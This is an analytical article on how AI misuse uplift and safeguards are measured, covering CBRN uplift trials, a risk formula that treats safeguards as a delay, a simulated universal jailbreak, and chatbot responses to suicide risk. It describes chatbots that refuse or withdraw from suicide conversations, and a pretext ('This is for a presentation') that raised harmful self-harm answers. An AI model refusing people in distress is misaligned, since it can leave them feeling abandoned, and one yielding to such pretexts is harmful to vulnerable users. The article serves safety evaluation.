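*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. On that view the two trials are compatible. Mid-2025 models helped novices a lot with knowledge and planning in on-screen tasks, but at most a little with completing laboratory work. Which result matters more for safety depends on whether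 would-be attackers are held back by planning or by practical skill.

### When the AI adds little

A model can give expert answers without giving people much uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Amazon with 527 participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They wrote plans for fictional attacks, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. Most participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The researchers left out complete beginners because they couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts because they might not need it.

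Participants who used the model did materially better than the search-only group in only one of the four fields, the radiological one. In the study, an improvement was material if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological plans that participants wrote with its help, and in 69% of the chemical ones. An evaluator who looked only at those ratings would have judged the model dangerous in all four fields.

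Earlier trials with weaker models also found little uplift. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes pairs of people who planned fictional attacks for six hours, either with the web alone or with the web and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which one more person completed the work with ChatGPT than with the internet alone, a difference far too small to draw any conclusion from.

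Uplift can be low because both groups fail or because both succeed. When both fail, as most people did on the core tasks in the laboratory, a better model could add a lot, and a safeguard that prevents little today may prevent much more next year. If most people already succeed without AI, even a perfect model can add little. For example, if 90% succeed with a search engine, AI can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

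The success rate without AI also limits what a safeguard can achieve. A safeguard that blocks all of the AI's help leaves people with the resources that the control group had. If 92% succeed with an unguarded system and 90% without AI, even perfect refusals can lower the success rate only to 90%. The absolute risk is then still very high, but reducing it requires other measures, such as controlling access to dangerous materials. A safeguard could lower the rate further if it affected more than the AI's answers, for example if monitoring led the police to someone they would otherwise have missed. Success rates can also hide a benefit of blocking the AI's help, because more people may try if AI lets them finish in a week instead of a month.

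Ratios are especially misleading when controls do well, because no group can succeed more than 100% of the time. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, points out that five times 25% is 125%. A developer that treated only a five-fold uplift as dangerous could therefore never classify a model as dangerous using a test where controls scored above 20%. In the laboratory trial, the highest possible ratio was about 15 for the core tasks, where 6.6% of controls succeeded, but only 1.8 for cell culture, where 55.3% did.

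The choice of controls matters as much as the resources they may use. A trial with novices doesn't measure how much AI would help governments and similarly equipped groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that these groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could still be more dangerous in their hands.

### The missing third group

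An uplift trial with two groups can show what an AI system adds, but it can't separate the effect of the system from that of its safeguards. Separating them would take three groups doing the same task: one without AI, one using the system without safeguards, and one using the system with safeguards. If 10% of the first group succeeded, 40% of the second and 30% of the third, the safeguards would remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of uplift, and people using the system with safeguards would still be three times as likely to succeed as people without AI.

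Combining two separate trials would not give the same information. Hong and colleagues switched classifiers off, while Zhang, Knight and colleagues left safeguards on. But one trial tested laboratory work and the other tested work on a computer, so subtracting one result from the other would mostly measure that difference.

Researchers have mostly studied what AI adds to people's abilities separately from what safeguards change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI developers, describes a trial by Anthropic in *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group of 8 to 10 people had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. No group had the ordinary, guarded Claude. Studies of safeguards often involve no users. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measures how safeguards change biology assistants' responses to benchmark questions, and states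 that claims about what people can do need other evidence.

A few studies have come closer. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with three groups and two versions of Claude 3, one with its usual training and one helpful-only. The third group presumably had no AI. The trial had 30 participants and found no significant uplift, so it provided very little evidence about the safeguards.

Amazon's trial compared people with and without the pre-release model. The company then trained the model further on the problems the trial found, updated its content filter, and tested again. The improved model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds. This result is useful for a release decision. But the second test came later, and falling below a threshold doesn't show how much uplift the safeguards removed, because a very small change can move a model from just above the threshold to just below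 it.

Newer models appear to give more uplift on written tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If these gains carry over to practical work, the laboratory results from 2025 are out of date.

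Sample size is one reason why the third group is rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the invented example, a trial needs about 30 people per group to detect the uplift from the unguarded system (10% versus 40%), but about 350 per group to detect the safeguard's effect (40% versus 30%). A developer that can afford the first comparison may not be able to afford the second, unless the safeguard removes most of the uplift.

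### Human scores and existing processes

Developers often skip the trial and compare the AI system's score with a human baseline, which is the score of people working without it. This comparison can show that a model outscores an expert, but not that a novice could use the model's answers.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They offer a checklist for designing and reporting better ones. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, how qualified they were, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain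 why.

It is easy to give the people and the model unequal resources. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a biological design task in which people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model. Giving people more resources makes the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. The short time limit for experts in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues could have had the opposite effect.

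An organisation that wants an AI system to take over work people already do needs a different baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for measuring marginal risk against the process the new system would replace. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows the right answers, such as deciding which grant applications to fund. Evaluators use automatic measurements to compare how consistent the two systems are when they repeat a task, how well and how quickly they do the work, and how they perform against each other in structured games.

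Their example resembles the contract-bid comparison described earlier, with an AI system replacing one of the two people who score each application. The AI made the review process faster and gave stable scores, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other. It also seemed to favour large companies slightly, and it created a new risk that applicants would hide instructions to the AI in their documents.

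The method depends on the assumption that the existing process already carries an acceptable level of risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such processes are often inconsistent or biased, and that people tend to accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong or there is no better option. If the existing process treats small companies unfairly, an AI system that copies it perfectly has a marginal risk of zero.

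## Combining both comparisons in one estimate of risk

A red team can measure how much a safeguard slows people down, and an uplift trial can measure how much AI helps them, but neither measures harm. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines both results in a formula, which they call an uplift model, to estimate R(none), R(pre) and R(post) for novices who attempt one kind of large-scale attack. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

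### The formula

The estimate needs these inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money, for example
- *T*, the time a person invests in an attempt, which varies between people according to a distribution f(t)
- *p*(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time t, with separate curves for no AI assistant, the unguarded assistant and the guarded one (p_none, p_pre and p_post)
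- *E*(r), the total time a person has to spend getting past the safeguards to obtain answers to r requests

Threat experts estimate a, D, f(t), p_none and p_pre, using tests of what the unguarded assistant can do to estimate p_pre. E comes from the red team's results.

The expected harm in the three situations is then:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(pre) = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

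The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of every length. Each line therefore multiplies the number of attempts by their average chance of success and by the damage per success. The uplift from the guarded assistant is:

U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's formula for R(none) has p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a mistake, since it would make the harm without AI equal to the harm with the unguarded assistant. The version above uses p_none, following the paper's definitions.

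### Safeguards as a delay

Clymer and colleagues work out the guarded curve, p_post, by adding the time that safeguards cost to the unguarded curve. If a person with the unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days, and:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose someone makes 3 requests a day, so that 30 requests take 10 days. If getting those 30 answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the person's chance of success on day 30 is what it would have been on day 10 without safeguards. The safeguards shift the curve of success over time to the right but don't lower the height it eventually reaches, so they wouldn't reduce the danger from someone with unlimited patience.

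To estimate E, the red team works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they take. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. A red team that kept losing its accounts would get little testing done, so the developer tells its members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their recorded time. A second red team finds out how much time to add by testing how hard it is to get back in after a ban.

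A simpler approach is to treat restrictions as a multiplier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm from each route as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success, minus a baseline. It then multiplies the harm with AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for more restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. A developer whose red team reports a delay in weeks would still have to decide how to convert that delay into a factor.

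### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success causes 1 unit of damage. Half of the attackers spend 10 weeks and half spend 30. All the figures here are invented.

| Situation | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 30 weeks | Average | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Unguarded assistant | 5% | 12% | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| Guarded assistant | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.5 |

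The unguarded assistant adds 6 units of harm a year and the guarded assistant adds 1, so the safeguard removes five sixths of the uplift. This reduction comes from delaying users. If the unguarded curve rises steadily between weeks 10 and 30, it reaches 5.5% after about 11.5 weeks. In 30 weeks, people using the guarded assistant get no further than that, so the safeguard delays them by more than 18 weeks.

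Whether this is safe enough depends on what the developer has promised. Clymer and colleagues want to show that risk stays below a threshold, but in one version of the claim the assistant must not "pose" risk above the threshold, and in another it must not "increase" risk above it. With a threshold of 3, the guarded assistant passes if the threshold applies to the uplift of 1 and fails if it applies to the total of 3.5.

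The same formula can compare safeguards with measures outside the AI system. Clymer and colleagues point out that making society more resilient, for example by securing critical infrastructure, would lower D or the chances of success instead of raising E. In the example, a safeguard that removed all the uplift would cut the yearly harm from 3.5 to 2.5, while halving D would cut it to 1.75.

### What the formula assumes about people

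Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | Does it fix what users do? |
|---|---|
| 1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | No, it limits the formula to slow kinds of harm |
| 2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, at an even rate | Yes |
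| 3. Attempts are independent | No, though it rules out attackers learning from each other |
| 4. AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes | No, it limits what the AI can change |
| 5. Users make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and just take longer | Yes |
| 6. Users aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Yes |

The equations use the same f(t) in all three situations. This adds a seventh assumption, that people invest the same amount of time whether or not they have AI, and however much the safeguards frustrate them.

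Changing one assumption at a time in the worked example gives very different results for the same safeguard:

| Change | Baseline harm | Harm with the guarded assistant | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| AI raises attempts from 100 to 130 | 2.5 | 4.55 | 2.05 |
| Safeguards put off 20 of the 100 attackers | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Half of the 30-week attackers give up after 10 weeks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
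| AI raises the damage per success by half | 2.5 | 5.25 | 2.75 |
| Other AI raises success without this assistant to 2% and 6% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

#### More attempts, or fewer

Thirty extra attempts double the uplift because none of them would have happened without AI. Each one adds its full 3.5% chance of success, while each of the original 100 adds only the 1 percentage point that the assistant contributes.

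This also means that a cautious developer is unlikely to correct the second assumption by using a high value for a. The formula uses the same a with and without AI, so raising it to 130 gives an uplift of only 1.3. To reach the correct 2.05, the developer would need to enter 205 attempts, far more than anyone expects. It is better to estimate the number of attempts separately with and without AI.

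Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combined both comparisons for lone attackers who try to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimated that future AI systems able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would double the share of people who try in a given year, both among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering (from 0.03 to 0.06 per million) and among those without one. The share stayed the same among people with a relevant doctorate. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. A rough calculation from Righetti's best guesses suggests that the increase would have been about half as large if nobody had become more likely to try.

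Safeguards can also reduce the number of attempts, which is different from delaying them because some people never start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models safeguards on downloadable AI models. Skilled users can remove these safeguards, but they can still deter a share of opportunistic users. They are worthwhile if the benefits of this deterrence outweigh the drawbacks, including the friction for people who use the model for defence.

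In the worked example, discouraging 20 attackers cuts the uplift to 0.3 only if they all abandon the attack. If they go ahead without AI, they cause a total of 0.5 units of harm and the uplift is 0.8. Evidence on what people do after a refusal is therefore as important to the estimate as the red team's results.

#### How long people persist

In the example, the uplift vanishes if the safeguards lead half of the more patient attackers to give up after 10 weeks. Quick progress with the assistant could also encourage attackers to persist. If half of the 10-week group carried on for 30 weeks as a result, the uplift would be 2.

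Righetti's report estimates f(t) from past attacks and a survey of experts and forecasters. Roughly half of attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. Righetti applied the same rates to everyone, but noted that people who expect to succeed might be willing to try for longer. If so, an AI system that makes success look more likely would change f(t) as well as p(t).

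The survey's median estimate of the chance that someone with a science or engineering degree would succeed without AI was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti multiplied the share of people who would last each length of time by their chance of success and added up the results, which is a simple version of the integral above. People who would persist for at least a year accounted for 63% of the expected successes, although they were about 5% of the attackers.

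Righetti concluded that AI would add a lot to the risk from novices only if it greatly sped up those who would stop after three to six months, a much larger group than those who would persist. A safeguard that delayed the larger group by a few months could therefore remove much of the uplift, even if it barely affected the most persistent attackers.

#### Damage and requests

The fourth assumption is that AI does not affect the damage per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead lets AI change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and compares current AI with a baseline of little or no AI use. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. All four factors contributed, and none stood out as the main cause.

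For one of the nine, cybersecurity experts made separate estimates, discussed their disagreements and then revised their figures. They disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attacks and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Even so, Clymer and colleagues' formula holds constant some of the inputs that experts find hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

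The fifth and sixth assumptions concern the requests. A real user might notice that the assistant refuses one type of question, look up the answer in a textbook, and use the assistant for everything else. Such a user would lose less time than E implies. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper limit for the number of useful requests per day. This accounts for users who make more requests than expected, but not for users who get the blocked answers elsewhere.

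The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether attempts succeed independently, as long as each attempt's chance of success stays the same. But if successes came in clusters, the worst years would have more of them.

#### Other AI systems

Suppose other AI systems give attackers a 2% chance of success after 10 weeks and a 6% chance after 30, compared with 1.5% and 5.5% for the guarded assistant. If attackers use whichever is better, they cause 4 units of harm a year with or without the guarded assistant, so its uplift is zero. Total harm has risen from 3.5 to 4 units a year and the developer's share has fallen from 1 to zero, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

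The zero does not justify removing the safeguard, because without it the assistant would cause 8.5 units of harm in this situation.

The uplift over the available-AI baseline is zero. People now cause 1.5 more units of harm than they would in a world with no AI. Clymer and colleagues' baseline could be either of these. They define it in their list of symbols as "No AI assistant deployed", but elsewhere they describe it as the existing level of risk if the developer doesn't deploy its own assistant. That existing level includes any help people already get from other companies' systems, and people disagree about whether a developer should count that help.

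The formula also needs a correction to account for a fallback. It shifts the entire unguarded curve by the delay, as if attackers made no progress by other means while the safeguards delayed them. In this example, it would give the guarded assistant a harm of 3.5 against a baseline of 4, an uplift of −0.5. With a long enough delay, almost any assistant would appear to reduce harm. That could be right for attackers who waste months on a system that refuses to help them, but most would presumably give up and try something else. Replacing p_post with the higher of p_post and the fallback curve avoids the problem.

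### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The formula assumes that the safeguards keep working, but they could fail all at once if someone published a method that defeated them for any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example inputs. Novices began attempts at random times, and on a chosen day the guarded assistant started to behave like the unguarded one. Anyone partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the faster, unguarded rate.

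The risk crossed the threshold three months after the failure and later levelled off. It didn't jump immediately because an attack takes time even with full help from the assistant. The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month of a warning, so it would have time to act. The published outline of the simulation's code doesn't subtract attacks that would have succeeded without AI, so the simulation compares the threshold with total risk.

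The three-month figure does not show that a particular product is safe, because it depends on the example inputs and on where the threshold is. Clymer and colleagues also describe the one-month response time as arbitrary. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within a few days of the failure, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes that the failure doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. News of a working method could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. In the worked example, a permanent failure would eventually raise the harm from 3.5 to 8.5 a year. If the failure also raised attempts to 130, the harm would reach 11.05 and would cross any threshold between 3.5 and 8.5 sooner.

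Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. AISI presents the formula as one possible approach that developers will need to adapt to their own circumstances.

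### Estimates with real inputs

No developer appears to have published a safety case that uses its own figures in this formula. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on developers' biological safeguards, describes the evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic as decent but "not a full valid safety case". According to GovAI, as of 2026 there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

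Righetti's study supplies two of the three quantities. The estimate is 0.15% without the advanced AI coaching and 1.0% with the coaching but without new safeguards. Both figures are very uncertain, and their 90% ranges overlap (0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

A larger survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, covers all three situations. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% with countermeasures. If we take these figures as R(none), R(pre) and R(post),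 the countermeasures remove about 90% of the uplift.

That reading gives AI safeguards too much credit. The countermeasures included a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and the experts gave one estimate for the whole package. If screening accounted for most of the reduction, the AI safeguards alone might have left the risk well above 0.4%. The 0.3% is also a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever AI the experts thought people would have by then, so it is not a true unaided baseline.

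In Clymer and colleagues' formula, multiplying every chance of success by five multiplies the harm by five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the mid-2025 laboratory trial of novices found a five-fold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. One possible reason is that skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, which a trial with novices doesn't cover, can also cause outbreaks. If the forecasters are right, a developer who multiplied the total risk of outbreaks by the ratio from such a trial would greatly overestimate the harm.

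## Comparing with an ideal response

An evaluator can also measure how far a guarded system falls short of the best response it could have given. In the invented population with 50 harms a year, this gap, R(post) − R(ideal), was 35. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate what people would do without AI, but has to decide what the best response is.

Much of the work on this question concerns conversations about suicide, where clinicians already have guidelines for good practice. These conversations are also common. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent.

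### Three meanings of "ideal"

Evaluators use at least three standards, often without saying which.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero harm | No answer contains harmful content | Share of answers with harmful content |
| Professional | The system does what a competent clinician would do | Ratings against a rubric (a scoring guide) written by clinicians |
| Feasible | The system does the best that any AI system could within its limits | Distance from the best system tested |

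Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they can't see a way forward, and it replies that it can't discuss this. The reply passes the zero-harm test because it contains nothing harmful, but it fails the professional standard because a clinician would ask whether the person was thinking about suicide.

The refusal may also do harm, so a system that never produces harmful content can still fall short of zero harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025) warn that a chatbot that withdraws from a conversation with someone at risk of suicide may discourage them from seeking help, or leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned. They had 43 therapists and trainees assess an open model, OLMo-2-32b.

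The feasible standard allows for what a chatbot can't do, such as visit the person or see their face. In other respects it could be higher than the professional standard, since a chatbot has no waiting list and is available at three in the morning. Nobody knows exactly how well a chatbot could respond, but the best system tested shows a level that is achievable, provided it didn't get its score by refusing legitimate requests.

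### How VERA-MH produces a rating

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, mainly applies the professional standard. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed it with clinicians and published the code. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

A language model first plays the user, following one of 100 personas, each with an age, a history and a level of suicide risk (30 high, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none). Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each, because people may mention suicidal thoughts late or indirectly. The simulated users can also leave the conversation, and many did, apparently in frustration.

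Another model then judges each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI system. The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. The first failure it finds in a dimension sets that dimension's rating to either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". If it finds no failure, the rating is "Best Practice".

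The last step tallies the ratings in a table of 20 numbers, four for each dimension, with no overall score. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, an earlier description of the test, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) called it unwise to reduce safety to one number. Spring Health still advertises a score of 82 out of 100 for its own AI and says the AI outperformed general-purpose chatbots. Buyers have reason to be cautious about that claim, since the company helped write the test and sells the product.

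VERA-MH evaluates only the text of the conversation. It doesn't account for pop-up warnings or arrangements for a human to step in, so it can underrate a product that relies on those safeguards. It also covers only suicide risk. SIM-VAIL, an audit described in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), used simulated users with depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment.

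### How the pass mark changes the result

Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model judge rated the chatbot as having given information about possible suicide methods in 2 conversations, and as potentially harmful in 45 for failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger. An evaluator who looked only for dangerous information would have missed nearly all of these failures.

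The pass mark matters as much as the rubric. Across all five dimensions, 30.7% of clinicians' ratings were best practice, 33.6% were suboptimal and 23.9% were potentially harmful. The rest were "not relevant", mainly because the user showed no sign of risk. Of the relevant ratings, 35% are passes if only best practice counts, and 73% are if suboptimal also counts.

Other evaluators use a middle grade. Scienceline describes a study that graded replies from 29 chatbots as adequate, marginal or inadequate. A reply with too little intervention was marginal if the researchers thought it didn't make suicide more likely. Someone reporting the results could count the marginal replies as passes or failures.

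### Whether the graders agree

A professional standard is only useful if professionals agree on it. Three of six clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations, and Bentley and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 17% of the time. Given how often they used each rating, two ratings picked at random would differ about 72% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 17/72 ≈ 0.76, which matches the published 0.77 apart from rounding. Bentley and colleagues treated 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement.

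| Comparison | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Four different model judges with each other | 0.78 | 0.73–0.82 |

This is a large improvement on the first attempt. In the concept paper, the judge matched individual clinicians in only 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the dimension, and tended to be too lenient.

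In more than a quarter of the remaining disagreements, one clinician chose best practice and another chose high potential for harm. The model judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus classed as potentially harmful. GPT-4o's false alarms roughly offset its misses, so its overall rate of potentially harmful ratings (21.8%) was close to the clinicians' (23.9%). GPT-4o is therefore better suited to estimating a chatbot's average performance than to deciding whether a particular conversation was safe.

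The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time, but the intended openness about suicidal thoughts only 37% of the time. This is a problem because reticent users are the hardest for chatbots to recognise.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, and all the study's authors were employees with equity in the company. Shared training may have raised the clinicians' agreement, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The study used only 10 personas, so its figures may not apply to the current version. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the recommended responses prevent suicides. Researchers would have to follow what happens to real users to find that out.

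### Chatbots and trained professionals

Another way to apply a professional standard is to give chatbots a test that professionals have already taken. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) did this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*. The test they used, SIRI-2, presents 24 remarks by a suicidal patient, each with two possible replies. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between these ratings and the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better.

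| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors after training in suicide intervention | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced Belgian crisis-line volunteers | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors before that training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

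Claude did better than every group of professionals in the comparison, but its score was nearly 24 points from the best possible. Its performance therefore looks much stronger when compared with what professionals achieve than with what the experts recommend. All three models also tended to rate replies as more appropriate than the experts did, and ChatGPT did so for 40 of the 48 replies.

McBain and colleagues ran the test in mid-2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The human scores come from studies in several countries, some from the 1990s, and the groups differed in training. RAND stressed in its press release about the study, *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), that the researchers had not tested how the models respond to suicidal people. A model that recognises a good reply may still write a bad one, and *Risk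 and Refusal* (2026) treats recognising and writing replies as separate tasks.

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 models with 8 clinicians. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, into transcripts of real and synthetic therapy, then asked the models and clinicians to classify each statement. They scored the results with F1, which combines the proportion of suicidal statements that were flagged and the proportion of flagged statements that were suicidal. A perfect score is 1.

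The clinicians averaged 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. The models got worse as conversations grew longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. An evaluator who cares only about beating clinicians would pass those eight, but one who wants performance to hold up over a long conversation would count their decline as a fault.

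Evaluations of the replies themselves are less favourable. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays designed by clinicians and found that they handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. In August, Axios' *Study* (2026) covered a larger evaluation, in which the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes the same reply also recommended support, so a rubric that only checked for a crisis line would pass it.

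### Tests and real conversations with Ash

Scores on simulated conversations may not predict what happens in real ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of conversation for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Slingshot AI makes Ash and employs four of the paper's six authors, so the company has an interest in the results.

The researchers first ran four published safety tests on Ash and six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two were too easy to separate the models, since every model gave safe answers almost every time. A third used requests about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use.

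| Harmful answers | Ash | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| All three topics | 6.2% | 18.0–52.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm only | 0.4% | 8.2–44.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, adding "This is for a presentation" | 10.0% | 10.5–58.1% |

One extra sentence raised Ash's rate on suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also used the general-purpose models without the instructions a company would add to a mental health product.

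In the fourth test, the choice of standard could reverse the ranking. The test uses 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. The GPT-5 models always directly answered the questions with very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Ash looks safest if every direct answer counts as a possible harm, but a competent professional would have little reason to avoid most of these very low-risk questions.

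The researchers then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, chosen at random from September and December 2025. A model judge flagged 800 of them as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash had still given the user crisis resources, such as the US crisis line number. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

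The three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of those the judge flagged, and 3.75% of the confirmed risks that the classifier missed. The first figure is small mainly because most conversations involve no risk. It also excludes failures in conversations that the judge didn't flag.

To check for those, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found a risk in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but with only six cases, the 95% interval for the share of risky conversations in which Ash provides crisis resources runs from about 54% to 100%.

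The audit's pass mark was also low, because giving someone a phone number doesn't make the rest of the conversation good. A conversation without the number isn't necessarily bad either, and in one of the three failures the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash. The audit counted missing crisis resources while the test counted harmful answers, so the real-use figures can't be compared with the test's 6.2%. The researchers had no real conversations with the other models, so the audit can't show whether people would have been safer using one of those.

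### Is it fair to compare a real system with an ideal?

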